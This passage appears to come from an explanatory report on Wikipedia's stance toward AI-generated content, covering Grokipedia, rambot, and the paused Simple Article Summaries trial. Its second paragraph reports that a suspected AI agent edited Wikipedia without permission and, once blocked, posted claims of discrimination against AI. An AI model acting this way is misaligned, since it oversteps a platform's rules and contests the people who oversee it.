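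The most permissive position is to let a model publish on its own, as Grok does on Grokipedia. Automation can cover far more subjects than volunteers can and keep entries up to date around the clock. Wikipedia has long accepted limited automation. In 2002, a program called rambot began turning US census data into short articles about towns. Such programs need approval and human supervision. Filling in a fixed template from a database also leaves much less room for invented facts than generating text with an LLM does.

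In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles on English Wikipedia and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a person using an LLM. Wikipedia blocked the agent for editing without permission. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that the agent then published posts alleging discrimination against AI.

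Editors had already resisted a more modest form of automated writing. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation began testing Simple Article Summaries, which would have given readers short AI-generated versions of articles. Editors called it a "ghastly idea" and a "PR hype stunt", and worried that hallucinations would damage trust in the site. The Foundation paused the project that month but remained interested in other uses of generative AI. The summaries would have left the articles unchanged, but a reader who stopped at the summary would have missed any qualification that the model left out.
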